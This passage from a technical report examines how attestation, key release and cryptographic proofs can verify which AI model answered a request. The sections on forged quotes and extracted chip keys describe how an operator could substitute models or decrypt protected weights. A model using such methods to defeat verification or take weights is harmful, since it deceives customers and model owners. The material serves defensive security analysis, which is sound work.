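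A bug in the measured program can make a receipt false without affecting the quote. Suppose a serving program hashes model A at start-up and switches to a smaller backup model when the GPU runs out of memory. The programmers forgot to make it update the hash, so it signs receipts that pair the backup's answers with A's hash. The chip has measured the program accurately, and the measurement matches the reference value because the approved version has the bug. The loading claim is true because A was loaded, but the computation claim is false because the backup produced the answers. Once someone finds the bug, the publisher can withdraw the reference value, but every earlier receipt from that version is in doubt. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for training, where attestation can confirm that a program used a privacy-protecting method but not that the programmers implemented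 it correctly.

Auditing the code would catch some bugs of this kind, but a provider may not want to publish it. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) writes that the customer then learns only that "something with this digest" is running, and proposes using two further TEEs. One builds the program from the secret source code and signs a record linking the program to that code. The other runs automated checks on the same code and signs the results. The prototype ran Bandit, which looks for common security mistakes in Python. Bandit would probably miss a program that reports the wrong model hash, because nothing about that looks insecure. A developer could also run many checks and show only the favourable results, so Imamura advises customers to specify which checks they require.

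An adapter can make the receipt false even if the code works as designed. Many serving systems keep one base model in memory and add a different adapter for each customer. If the program hashes the base model at start-up and later fetches the adapter without hashing it, the receipt contains only the base model's hash, although the base model and adapter together produced the answer.

An adapter can change a model's behavior substantially. In one *Trusted Model Environment* experiment, an adapter with about 2% as many parameters as the full model cut the success rate of prompts designed to extract private text from 100% to 18%. An adapter could also be trained to raise that rate. *Trusted Model Environment* includes the adapter in its model hash, which solves the problem as long as the program cannot load another adapter afterwards. PAL\*M lists adapters separately in its fine-tuning records,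 but an inference record has only one model hash, so the code has to make sure that this hash covers any adapter.

Imamura describes the Integrity Measurement Architecture, a Linux kernel feature that hashes files as programs open them and adds the hashes to an append-only register. With suitable settings, it would record an adapter read from disk, but it would presumably miss one loaded straight into memory from the network.

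A program could also pass the question to another machine and sign the reply. Model A would sit unused in protected memory with the correct hash while an unprotected server elsewhere ran model B. The loading claim would be true, but the computation claim would be false because the answer didn't come from the weights on this machine. The GPU's attestation wouldn't reveal the problem, since it shows only that the GPU is genuine and correctly configured. Auditors therefore have to examine every network connection the program can make and any settings file that could name another server.

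For a model that fits on one server, the measured software could block connections to other model servers. Larger models need those connections, so every server would have to verify the next one's attestation before sending it any work. PAL\*M doesn't include this check and assumes that the weights fit in the GPU's memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest quantizing weights that don't fit, but this would give the customer a different model with a different hash.

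## Confidential inference services and the release of model weights

Laminator and PAL\*M are designed mainly to show which model ran. Companies that design or sell confidential inference usually want instead to hide the customer's data, the model's weights or both from whoever runs the machines. Their systems use the same kind of attestation, so some also let an outsider check the weights. Others let an outsider check only the serving software, and some allow neither check.

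### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

The June 2025 design paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, describes three parties. The model owner has the weights, the data owner sends the prompts, and the operator (the paper's "service provider") runs the hardware. Each assumes that the other two might be attackers. The model owner doesn't want the operator to copy the weights, the data owner doesn't want anyone to read the prompts, and the operator wants to assure them both that it can't copy the weights or read the prompts.

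The weights sit in ordinary cloud storage in encrypted form. A small program inside a TEE, the loader, decrypts them, runs the model and returns the answers. The operator controls everything outside the TEE, including the loader's only connection to the network. To get the decryption key, the loader has to attest:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays on a key server.
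2. The loader starts in the TEE, generates a temporary key pair, and obtains an attestation document that contains the public key.
3. It sends this document and the encrypted data key to the key server through the operator's connection.
4. The key server checks the signature and the measurements. If it approves them, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's temporary public key, and sends it back.
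5. The loader recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The operator carries all these messages but doesn't have the temporary private key, so it can't read the data key.

Anyone who controls the key server can defeat the scheme. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who took over the model owner's administrator account could edit one policy and decrypt everything. The owner can run a key server on its own machine, but must then write code that checks attestation documents correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn is difficult. The third option is to run the key server inside the TEE, so the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this.

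Retired software is another risk. If an old loader has a known flaw and is still on the key server's approved list, an attacker can run it, exploit the flaw and take the weights.

The loader is designed so that one version can run many different models. Its measurement is the same whichever model it loads, so a customer who verified it would learn nothing about the weights. The customer could check the serving software only if its source were public and its build reproducible. The paper also allows a setup where only the model owner and the operator see the source, in which case customers can check neither the software nor the weights.

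Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the version of confidential inference the company was working on. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often. The loader runs in a separate virtual machine and accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. If the loader runs correctly, the data should stay confidential whatever the rest of the server does.

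That goal doesn't cover which model answers. The untrusted part still sends the requests and presumably chooses the model for each one, so a mistake there could give a customer the wrong model without exposing any data.

Anthropic also relied on its compute providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines, because features for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. The company said it was too early to forecast what it might offer customers. One idea it was exploring was to have other parties validate the trusted code and run independent key servers, which would directly help outsiders. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

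### Attested key release in the Weight Custody Manifest

Some companies want to run a lab's confidential model on their own machines, so the lab needs assurance that they can't copy the weights. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification from September 2026, applies attested key release to this case. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that WCM "protects the model from the customer."

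The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for decrypting them. It lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder signs it, and so does the custodian, who runs the key broker, the service that holds the decryption key. The manifest can also link to an OpenSSF Model Signing signature, which shows who published the weights.

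Siddique explains the exchange in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

1. The custodian configures the broker to accept one particular manifest. Otherwise an attacker could write a more lenient one and sign it with their own keys.
2. The serving program starts in a TEE on the customer's machine and asks the broker for a challenge.
3. The broker sends a fresh challenge that works only once.
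4. The hardware signs evidence covering the challenge, the program's measurement and a temporary public key. If the policy requires a GPU, the program also sends evidence from the GPU.
5. The broker checks the certificates, signatures and freshness, confirms that no issuer has revoked anything, and looks for the measurement on the manifest's list.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it.
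7. The program decrypts the weights and starts serving. It has to renew its authorization at set intervals, and if it fails to, it must stop serving and erase the key.

Step 6 protects against a relay, because a machine that forwards another machine's valid evidence receives a key it can't read. Step 7 is harder to guarantee because it relies on the program to erase its own key. Siddique points out that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory.

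The broker also can't determine whether the approved software is safe, so someone has to check the code for ways to export the weights before adding its measurement to the list.

Even finding the right measurement can be difficult. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the problem in the company's version of Kubernetes. Launch measurements don't cover applications that start later, so two different applications on the same machine have identical attestations. With those alone, either application could have fetched the other's secrets, so Confidential AI had to add a separate way to identify each one. In its example of a licensed model, the broker refuses the key to a different program or to the right program started with different options.

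### What the public tests cover

WCM comes with a public example in which a program requests the key twice. Siddique ran it for this article with version 0.28.2 of the software library. The first request contained an approved measurement, and the broker released the key. The second contained an unapproved measurement, and the broker rejected the request.

Both requests used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The broker and the serving program ran in one ordinary Python process, with no TEE and no model weights. The example shows that the broker applies the list correctly, but it doesn't test encrypted key delivery or whether the hardware keeps anything secret.

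The reference software passes a suite of 91 tests. Help Net Security counts 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests across four levels, which cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, custody of the key while the program runs, and the records for models derived from other models. The tests use processor evidence from made-up certificate roots, and none of them verifies a GPU's signature. A broker that accepted forged GPU evidence could therefore pass all 91. Siddique describes the suite as a self-test, not an independent certification.

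OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the design works on real chips, but it comes from the company promoting the standard. A builder would still have to test the machines it plans to use. No test of this kind can detect an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key, because that attacker's signatures are valid.

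### Why key release doesn't identify the model that answered

Suppose a hospital group licenses model A and runs it under WCM for its clinics. The broker verifies an approved server and releases A's key. The next day, the server is overloaded, so the IT department sends half of the clinics' questions to model B, a free model on an ordinary machine. The clinics receive B's answers to those questions under A's name.

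The IT department has not broken any rule in the manifest. Model A's weights are still readable only on the approved server, which keeps renewing its authorization on time. The broker's records are accurate and show nothing unusual. The rule that only approved machines can open these weights restricts where model A can run, but the clinic's answer can still come from model B, whose weights need no key.

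The same thing could happen inside the approved server. If its software can load other models, as the generic loader in the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design can, the IT department could run B there without changing the measurement.

Key release does give the broker good evidence about loading. It shows that approved software on genuine hardware received A's key at a certain time, and if that software works as intended, it probably then loaded A. The broker learns nothing about any particular answer, however, and the clinic may never see even the evidence about loading. OPAQUE draws a similar distinction for open-weight models. OPAQUE (2026) states that having the weights and controlling the machines doesn't prove that an approved model ran unmodified, and offers TRACE for that purpose. (TRACE's sample record doesn't tie a model to an output either.)

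To fill this gap, the approved software would have to refuse all other weights and sign a receipt for each answer, as in AIR.

### Cohere: two ways to verify a server

In the hospital example, the evidence goes to the model's owner. Some hosted services, such as Model Vault Encrypted from the language model developer Cohere, send it to the customer instead. Cohere's customers run a proxy, a small program on their own network that verifies the server before sending it any data. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways to verify the server, depending on its processor.

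On AMD servers, the proxy uses the background-check model, in which it acts as the verifier and checks the server's raw evidence itself. For the GPU, it relies on a signed result from NVIDIA's verification service.

Intel servers use the passport model. The server sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, which returns a signed token valid for a few minutes, and the proxy checks the token. Intel therefore both makes the processor and judges its evidence. Customers can ask for proof that Intel's verification service was itself running unmodified code in SGX enclaves. This proof would help against a rogue employee at the service, but it also relies on Intel's chips, so it offers little to a customer who distrusts them.

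With either method, the hardware report's free field binds the server's public key to the TEE, as in AIR, but here the key is for encryption. The proxy encrypts requests with this key, so neither Cohere nor the network equipment in between can read them. The encryption also supports the delivery claim, because in Oblivious HTTP, the standard Cohere uses, only a party that can decrypt the request can produce a valid encrypted response.

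Cohere lists the firmware, the kernel, the inference software, the rules for which containers may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver as the parts measured in the evidence. The model's weights aren't on the list. They would be covered if Cohere built them, or their hash, into one of the measured parts, but Cohere doesn't promise this in its documentation. On this description, customers can check the serving software but not the weights.

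Every response includes an attestation certificate that customers can check automatically. Cohere says it confirms the policy, the processor, the GPU and the software. To be an inference receipt, it would also need hashes of the model, the request and the answer.

### Google and Apple

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run AI features that are too demanding for a phone. Google's announcement cites suggestions in Magic Cue and summaries in the Recorder app on Pixel phones as examples.

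A request passes through two kinds of server. The phone first connects to servers with AMD processors, which use SEV-SNP to hide their memory from Google. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), these servers are attested before the phone connects. The AMD servers then pass the request to servers with Google's own TPUs, which run the model. Google describes the TPU platform's privacy and security properties as "comparable to a typical TEE". The servers attest to each other and encrypt the traffic between them.

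Song argued that TEE attestation doesn't work on TPUs. Google's design shows that some form of attestation is possible there, but another Google server checks the TPU server. Google also makes the chip, writes the software and owns the model. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that only signed software can run. This stops an intruder from installing their own program, but it wouldn't stop Google, assuming Google controls the signing.

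An outside review gives users some further assurance about parts of the serving software. The security company NCC Group (2025) read the source code of the servers that receive requests, and examined the relay that hides users' internet addresses and the log used to match the running software to published records. But an outsider still can't check the weights. Gemini's weights are secret, so even a phone that received their hash would have nothing independent to compare it with. According to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*, Google promises in its technical brief to provide more transparency and attestation in later releases.

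Apple's equivalent is Private Cloud Compute, which it is expanding onto Google's machines. Google Cloud lists the main parts as Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan chip, which provides a root of trust for starting the machine. Apple and Google wrote the host software together and made it open source. Because Apple provides the service and Google operates the machines, the system relies more on attestation than Google's own service does. Intel's and NVIDIA's chips help protect Apple's users from Google, though the system also includes Google's own Titan chip.

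The open host software lets outsiders examine what Google runs underneath Apple's service. None of the listed parts identifies a model, so whether anyone can check the weights depends on what Apple includes in the software that the hardware measures.

### Tinfoil: checking the weights as the server reads them

Tinfoil, a company that hosts models in TEEs, lets customers check the weights through a system called Modelwrap. The weights are loaded after the hardware has made its measurements, so Modelwrap puts their expected hash in the measured software, along with code that compares the weights with that hash whenever the server reads them (Tinfoil, 2026).

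The standard Linux feature dm-verity divides a read-only disk into small blocks and builds a Merkle tree from their hashes. When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. If the operator has changed even one bit of that block, the hashes don't match and the read fails.

This takes only a few steps per block, even for a very large model. With the usual settings, a block has 4,096 bytes and a hash has 32, so one block of the tree holds 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes. A one-terabyte disk has about 244 million blocks, and the tree needs four levels above them:

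244 million → 1.9 million → 14,900 → 117 → 1

Unlike PAL\*M, Modelwrap doesn't need a separate pass over all the weights before the server can use them, because the kernel hashes each block as the server loads it.

The root hash also has to reach the customer in a form they can trust. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes a public GitHub repository with a configuration file containing the hashes of the firmware, virtual machine image and weights. An automated process on GitHub builds a release from this file, calculates the measurement that the hardware should report, and adds it to a public log. The customer's software checks the server's hardware report against the logged measurement, and for the rest of the session accepts only the connection key that came with that report.

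If the operator changed the root hash in the configuration, the server's measurement would no longer match the one in the log. The kernel would reject the disk if the operator swapped it without changing the configuration.

Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the tool that prepares the disk, is open source and produces the same disk image each time from a given version of a model on Hugging Face. Anyone can therefore check Tinfoil's root hash by downloading the public weights, building the image and comparing the hashes. A match supports the file claim as long as the Hugging Face copy is the genuine model. Together with the hardware report, it also gives good support to the loading claim.

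The computation claim is less secure. The kernel checks data as it is read from the disk but doesn't check the copy in the GPU's memory, so an attacker who got into the running server could still change the weights there. Customers also have to trust that vLLM, the open-source program Tinfoil uses to serve models, uses the weights properly and adds nothing to them. A separate server routes each request and could send it to the wrong model, so Tinfoil's *Simple attestation architecture* has that server, whose code is public, attest too.

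The customer's software checks the server only at the first request. This is reasonable for the customer, because later answers arrive over the same encrypted connection, but it is less useful for convincing anyone else. A customer complaining to a regulator could have made up the answer, because an ordinary encrypted connection doesn't leave a signature on the text. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey by an individual, reports that Tinfoil's responses can also carry a receipt tying the attestation to the hash of the weights. A receipt that also covered the request and the answer would solve this problem.

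### Reference values and public logs

All these checks compare a measurement with a reference value, and usually the company under scrutiny publishes that value:

| System | Who supplies the software's reference values | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weight Custody Manifest | The builder and the custodian, in the signed manifest | Depends on whether the serving software is public; nothing about which weights answered |
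| Cohere | Cohere, in signed public releases | The serving software |
| Google | Google, with a log that NCC Group examined | Parts of the serving software |
| Tinfoil | Tinfoil, in a public log | The serving software and, for public models, the weights |

A dishonest hosting company could approve a version of its own software that records one customer's prompts. It could add a few lines to its server code, build the new version and publish the new measurement as a reference value. The customer's software would find that the server's measurement matches the reference value, and connect.

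A public append-only log makes this much harder to hide. The log is a growing Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs the root. Anyone can ask for a short proof that an entry is in the tree, and another that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. If customers' software accepts only measurements that appear in the log, the company has to log the bad version's measurement before it can use that version. Everyone can then see the entry, and the company can't remove it without making the second proof fail.

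The log's operator could show one customer a false tree. Customers or independent observers can detect this only by comparing the signed roots they receive.

A log also doesn't block a bad version; it only records it, and somebody has to notice the entry. If customers' software automatically accepts each new entry, prompts may leak before anyone checks the log.

Cohere's AMD proxy installs a new policy only after checking a signature that ties it to the project's official release process and to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Cohere therefore says that customers depend on GitHub only for availability and don't have to trust it. This may be a little optimistic, because if the release process runs on GitHub's machines, as is common, someone who controlled GitHub could probably produce a malicious release with a valid signature. Customers could detect it by rebuilding the software from source,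 which Cohere says is possible.

When the source is closed, an outsider can't do that. The log shows that the software changed on a certain day, but not whether the company fixed a bug or started recording prompts. *Attestable Audit*'s approach of testing secret code inside a TEE would help, but only with problems the automated tests look for.

Closed weights cause a similar problem. A provider could publish the root hash of a secret model, and the hardware could enforce it as it does for Tinfoil. Customers could then confirm that they were all getting the same model and that it was the same one as last month. But only someone with access to the weights could tell them whether the hash belonged to the advertised model or to a cheaper one the provider had used from the start, and whether a later change was an improvement or a downgrade.

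## What follows when a hardware attestation key is extracted

Every scheme described so far that uses trusted hardware assumes that the chip keeps its signing key secret. AIR's guarantees about the TEE, for example, are void if that assumption fails. In 2025, university researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract such keys from Intel server processors that still had fully trusted status.

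### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed WireTap, an attack using equipment that SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* prices at under $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the team's October 2025 extension of the attack to newer chips. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed Battering RAM, which uses a device that KU Leuven prices at under 50 euros. The Hacker News describes a later attack, DDRop. These four attacks need physical access to the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes BadFuse, which needs only control of the server's software and firmware.

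| Attack | Processors | What it yields | Access | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | SGX attestation key | Physical | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation; AMD with SEV-SNP | Readable SGX memory; a break of AMD's attestation | Brief physical | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel Xeon, 5th generation; AMD Zen 5 | Intel: the key behind SGX and TDX attestation. AMD: signing keys from inside a VM | Physical | Under $1,000 |
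| DDRop | Intel and AMD server chips | A break of TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP protection | Brief physical, plus control of the software | Under $200 |
| BadFuse | AMD EPYC Milan | The seed for the chip's attestation keys | Control of software and firmware | No special hardware |

According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier work estimated that the equipment for this type of attack cost about $170,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted a key within 45 minutes. The attacked machine was "in fully trusted status", the researchers told The Hacker News (2025), so even a customer who required up-to-date firmware would have accepted its attestation reports.

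### What a stolen key can sign

On Intel servers, Intel's root key certifies a provisioning key in each chip. The provisioning key certifies an attestation key, which signs quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted a provisioning key, so they could certify attestation keys they had generated themselves and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report without a TEE.

Suppose the dishonest provider from earlier sections has a key like this. It runs the cheap model B on an ordinary server and writes its own quote. It sets the quote's boot registers to the reference values of the audited serving program, and RTMR3 to the value that loading model A would have produced. It fills the free field with a hash covering both the customer's nonce and a receipt key that it generated outside any TEE. It then signs the quote and starts issuing receipts that name A.

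A customer who runs every check in the AIR procedure will find nothing wrong. The signature chains to Intel's root key, the measurements match, the nonce is fresh, and the quote contains the right receipt key. Key binding, which exposed the impostor with a saved quote, doesn't help here because the provider wrote the quote itself. A public log of reference values doesn't help either, since the provider can copy the values from it.

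The model hash in such a receipt is the provider's unsupported claim, as in Sharif's scheme. The customer is worse off than under that scheme in one respect, because a provider caught with a forged quote could blame an unknown thief. That excuse would be much harder to use if the provider also had to sign each receipt with its ordinary key.

Chuang and colleagues ran a language model front end with no TEE protection, and it passed NVIDIA's confidential computing attestation using a GPU report from a different computer. They didn't need to extract a key from a GPU, because the link between the GPU and the VM depends on measured software in the VM, and they could forge the VM's measurements.

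On AMD's Zen 5 chips, researchers extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential VM, but not the chip's own attestation key. This is still serious for inference receipts, because a receipt key sits in the same kind of protected memory. An operator who extracted one could sign false receipts under a genuine hardware report. Requesting fresh reports wouldn't help, because the operator still has the machine and can keep getting genuine reports from the program running on it.

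Forged reports also defeat attested key release. A key broker that accepts one will encrypt the weight key for an unprotected machine. The operator can then copy the weights and keep the copy even if the authorization is later withdrawn.

Each chip has its own key, so a stolen key can sign only reports that name the chip it came from. But most customers will accept any genuine chip with current firmware, so an attacker with a key from one machine can give them false reports about any number of servers.

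### Why the operator is the hard case

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that TEEs separate who runs the chip, such as a cloud company, from who secures it, such as Intel. The physical attacks show that this separation holds only if whoever runs the chip doesn't tamper with the hardware.

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that Intel and AMD exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models. Users therefore have to trust the place where the machine is kept, which an attestation report doesn't describe.

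This exclusion is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider, because data centres have locks and guards. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that the likely attackers include rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians, law enforcement, and people who tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. Most of them would have to get past the operator's security or abuse a position of trust. An operator that wants to cheat would not have to do either. It can take a server out of service for as long as it likes, and KU Leuven warns that the attack leaves no trace.

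In model substitution, the suspected attacker is the provider. If the provider also runs the machines, it controls physical access to them and keeps the maintenance records. Most research systems for model attestation exclude this case. PAL\*M (Chantasantitam et al.), for instance, excludes physical attacks, among which it counts swapping a GPU.

A provider that rents machines from a cloud company normally can't open them. But it could buy a server of its own, extract the key at leisure, and tell customers that reports signed with that key come from the cloud company's data centre.

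### Patches and revocation

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing out that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It doesn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, but it recommends an integrity mode on newer Xeon chips as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's statement *TEE.fail* (2025) adds 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to the list of those affected, and leaves the company's position unchanged. AMD planned no mitigations for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) because it considers physical attacks out of scope.

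AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a different physical attack, on the security processor inside its chips. AMD said this attack was outside its threat model too, but still released firmware updates.

An update is unlikely to fix TEE.fail on current Intel chips. Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that microcode (updatable instructions inside the processor) cannot change how the memory encryption works. The weakness arose because Intel gave up some encryption strength so that SGX could protect up to a terabyte of memory on servers. SGX on older PC chips had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, which is too little for large models.

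Even when an update does fix a flaw, it may not restore trust in a chip whose secrets have leaked. AMD designed SEV-SNP to handle this by giving each firmware version its own key. In simplified form, the secret for version *v* is

s_v = H^(255 − v)(s_root)

where s_root is a seed in the chip and H^(255 − v) means applying a hash function 255 − *v* times. Newer firmware gets a secret that has gone through fewer hashes. It can compute the older secrets by hashing again, but old firmware can't run the hash backwards to get the newer ones. A customer who insists on a recent version should therefore be safe from anyone who broke an old one.

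Shen and Qin extracted s_root itself from EPYC Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. Anyone with that seed can compute the secret for every firmware version, including those AMD hasn't released yet, so requiring newer firmware doesn't help. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step of the attack as a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021. AMD told the researchers that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first. This reasoning assumes that the host, who chooses the firmware, is honest, but SEV-SNP is supposed to work even when the host is dishonest. A cautious customer should reject Milan chips.

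Revocation is the standard remedy for a stolen key. Intel publishes revocation lists that verifiers can download, and once a chip is on the list, its reports fail verification. But someone has to report the theft first, and an operator who extracted a key from its own server has no reason to. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether or not the key has been stolen. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that even after a report, the chip maker may take some time to act.

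An attacker may also have extracted the key months or years before the present owner installed the machine. Elod raises this possibility for second-hand processors in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's support forum. An honest buyer can protect itself by resetting the keys when it installs the machine, as Sakurai suggests, using a facility such as SGX Factory Reset.

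### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

If an attacker needs to touch the machine, it helps to know who can. Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets an organization vouch for the machines it controls:

1. The organization reads the unique ID of each processor from evidence signed by the chip maker.
2. It signs a certificate for each ID and publishes the certificates.
3. The customer verifies a machine's hardware report as usual, then checks that the ID in the report or the chip maker's certificate also appears in one of the organization's certificates.

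An extra check of the processor's ID defeats a provider who buys a server, extracts its key and claims to be renting from a cloud company. The chip maker's certificate ties the extracted key to the processor in the purchased server, so the ID won't match. In tests the check took about 5 milliseconds. The organization can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an Internet-Draft, sets out a format for them. The endorsements have no built-in way to revoke them, and Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default. If a cloud company sold a server one year after its endorsement was issued, the endorsement could stay valid for another four. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter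 periods.

Other schemes use more evidence than a signed list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes Data Center Execution Assurance, which ties a confidential VM to a data centre through a TPM. Each TPM report takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds. *Mind the Gap*, a post about the same design, describes it as combining two roots of trust, one from the chip maker and one from the data centre's operator. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared public registry of processors and their locations. Its members can inspect a machine in person, and adding one takes a majority vote.

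All of these help against someone who doesn't control the data centre. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines, and leaves the organization responsible for keeping them out. If the customer suspects the operator, a certificate from the operator is only the operator's own claim that the machine is in its building. The Alliance's inspections are better in this respect because outsiders carry them out, but an inspector sees the machine on only one day of the years the operator has it.

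### Making cheating expensive

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting co-hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, recommends enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least detect and record them. Tamper detection may not stop a determined attacker, but it could make a covert attack much more expensive. If the operator is the potential attacker, someone else would have to install the enclosure and read its records.

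Attestation might also be good enough for commercial disputes, even though an operator can defeat it. Without it, a provider can swap models by changing a line of configuration and call it a mistake if anyone notices. To swap models undetected when attestation is in place, the provider has to take a server apart, extract a key and write software to forge reports. Several employees would probably know, and any of them could tell a journalist or a court. The savings from a cheaper model may not be worth that risk to a company with a reputation to lose. Attestation would also still catch honest mistakes, because a provider that loads the wrong model by accident doesn't forge a report.

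This argument is fairly convincing for large, well-known providers but weaker for a small hosting company that could close and reopen under another name. The cost of extraction also doesn't rise with the number of false answers, because a single key can sign reports for a whole fleet. Customers could look for this by comparing the processor IDs in their reports, since one chip that seemed to serve thousands of customers at once would be suspicious.

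### Who can still rely on attestation

Attestation is still very useful to a cloud customer who worries mainly about remote intruders. Such intruders can't attach a device to the server's memory, and the cloud company has its own reasons to keep strangers away from the hardware. But the customer does have to insist on current firmware. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that works every time and needs a malicious host but no physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes for what appears to be the same flaw, because software attacks are within the threat model.

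Customers of a provider that rents machines from an independent cloud company are also reasonably protected if they check the machine's location, but they then depend on the cloud company not helping the provider cheat.

A lab that sends its encrypted weights to a customer's building has much less protection. The customer has the machine, the weights may be worth far more than the equipment, and one successful extraction is enough to expose them. Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE, which designed the Weight Custody Manifest for this situation, refers users to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

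Attestation fails most clearly for a state that wants to check a rival's data centre. The rival controls the site, can afford far more than $1,000, and may think the outcome is worth years of work. The AViD report concludes that attestations from trusted hardware inside an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against an attacker with a state's resources. It suggests adding sensors that measure physical signals, such as power use, from outside. These may be harder to manipulate, but they give only a rough picture of what the chips are doing.

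## Proving the computation without trusting the chip: FlashProve

A provider can support the computation claim by attaching a mathematical proof to the answer, without relying on a secret key in a chip. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary computer. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that makes such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) lists the builders as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The code is free to use.

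Anthropic had earlier publicly committed to building a "prototype of provable inference", which *AViD Workshop 2026* describes as a way of signing a model's outputs. In its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), the company cites the problems of model substitution and tampering. A company could also learn from a proof that somebody had broken into one of its servers.

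### Commitments, short proofs and zero knowledge

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a model hash, a commitment is a short value that fixes a large amount of data, so the provider can't later switch weights without anyone noticing. Checking anything against a model hash requires the whole file. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that with a commitment, the provider can instead open a few chosen positions and prove that the values there are the committed ones.

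The checker needs to look at only a few positions because the provider encodes the data before committing to it. FlashProve uses a Reed–Solomon code, which treats a list of numbers as points on a curve and records extra points on the same curve. If it records twice as many points as there are numbers, two different lists disagree at more than half of the points. A checker who looks at 20 random points would then miss the difference less than once in a million tries. Without the code, a provider could change one weight among billions, and a random sample would almost never include it.

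The proof has to be succinct, meaning that it is much smaller than the computation and that checking it is quicker than repeating the computation. It also has to be sound, meaning that a provider has almost no chance of producing a passing proof of a false statement.

Zero knowledge means that the checker learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. Cryptographers define this with a thought experiment. If a program that has never seen the weights can produce imitations that nobody can tell from real proofs, then real proofs can't contain information about the weights. (The program can't be used to cheat, because it gets to know the checker's random choices in advance and a real provider doesn't.)

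### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, describe a classic shortcut for checking the result, called Freivalds' algorithm. Take two small matrices, with a semicolon starting each new row:

*A* = [1, 2; 3, 4]  *B* = [5, 6; 7, 8]  *AB* = [19, 22; 43, 50]

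Suppose the provider reports a result *C* with 51 in place of 50. After seeing *C*, the checker picks two random numbers, *r* = (2, 5), and computes

*rA* = (2·1 + 5·3, 2·2 + 5·4) = (17, 24)

(*rA*)*B* = (17·5 + 24·7, 17·6 + 24·8) = (253, 294)

*rC* = (2·19 + 5·43, 2·22 + 5·51) = (253, 299)

The last two lines would agree if *C* were correct. They don't, so the checker rejects it.

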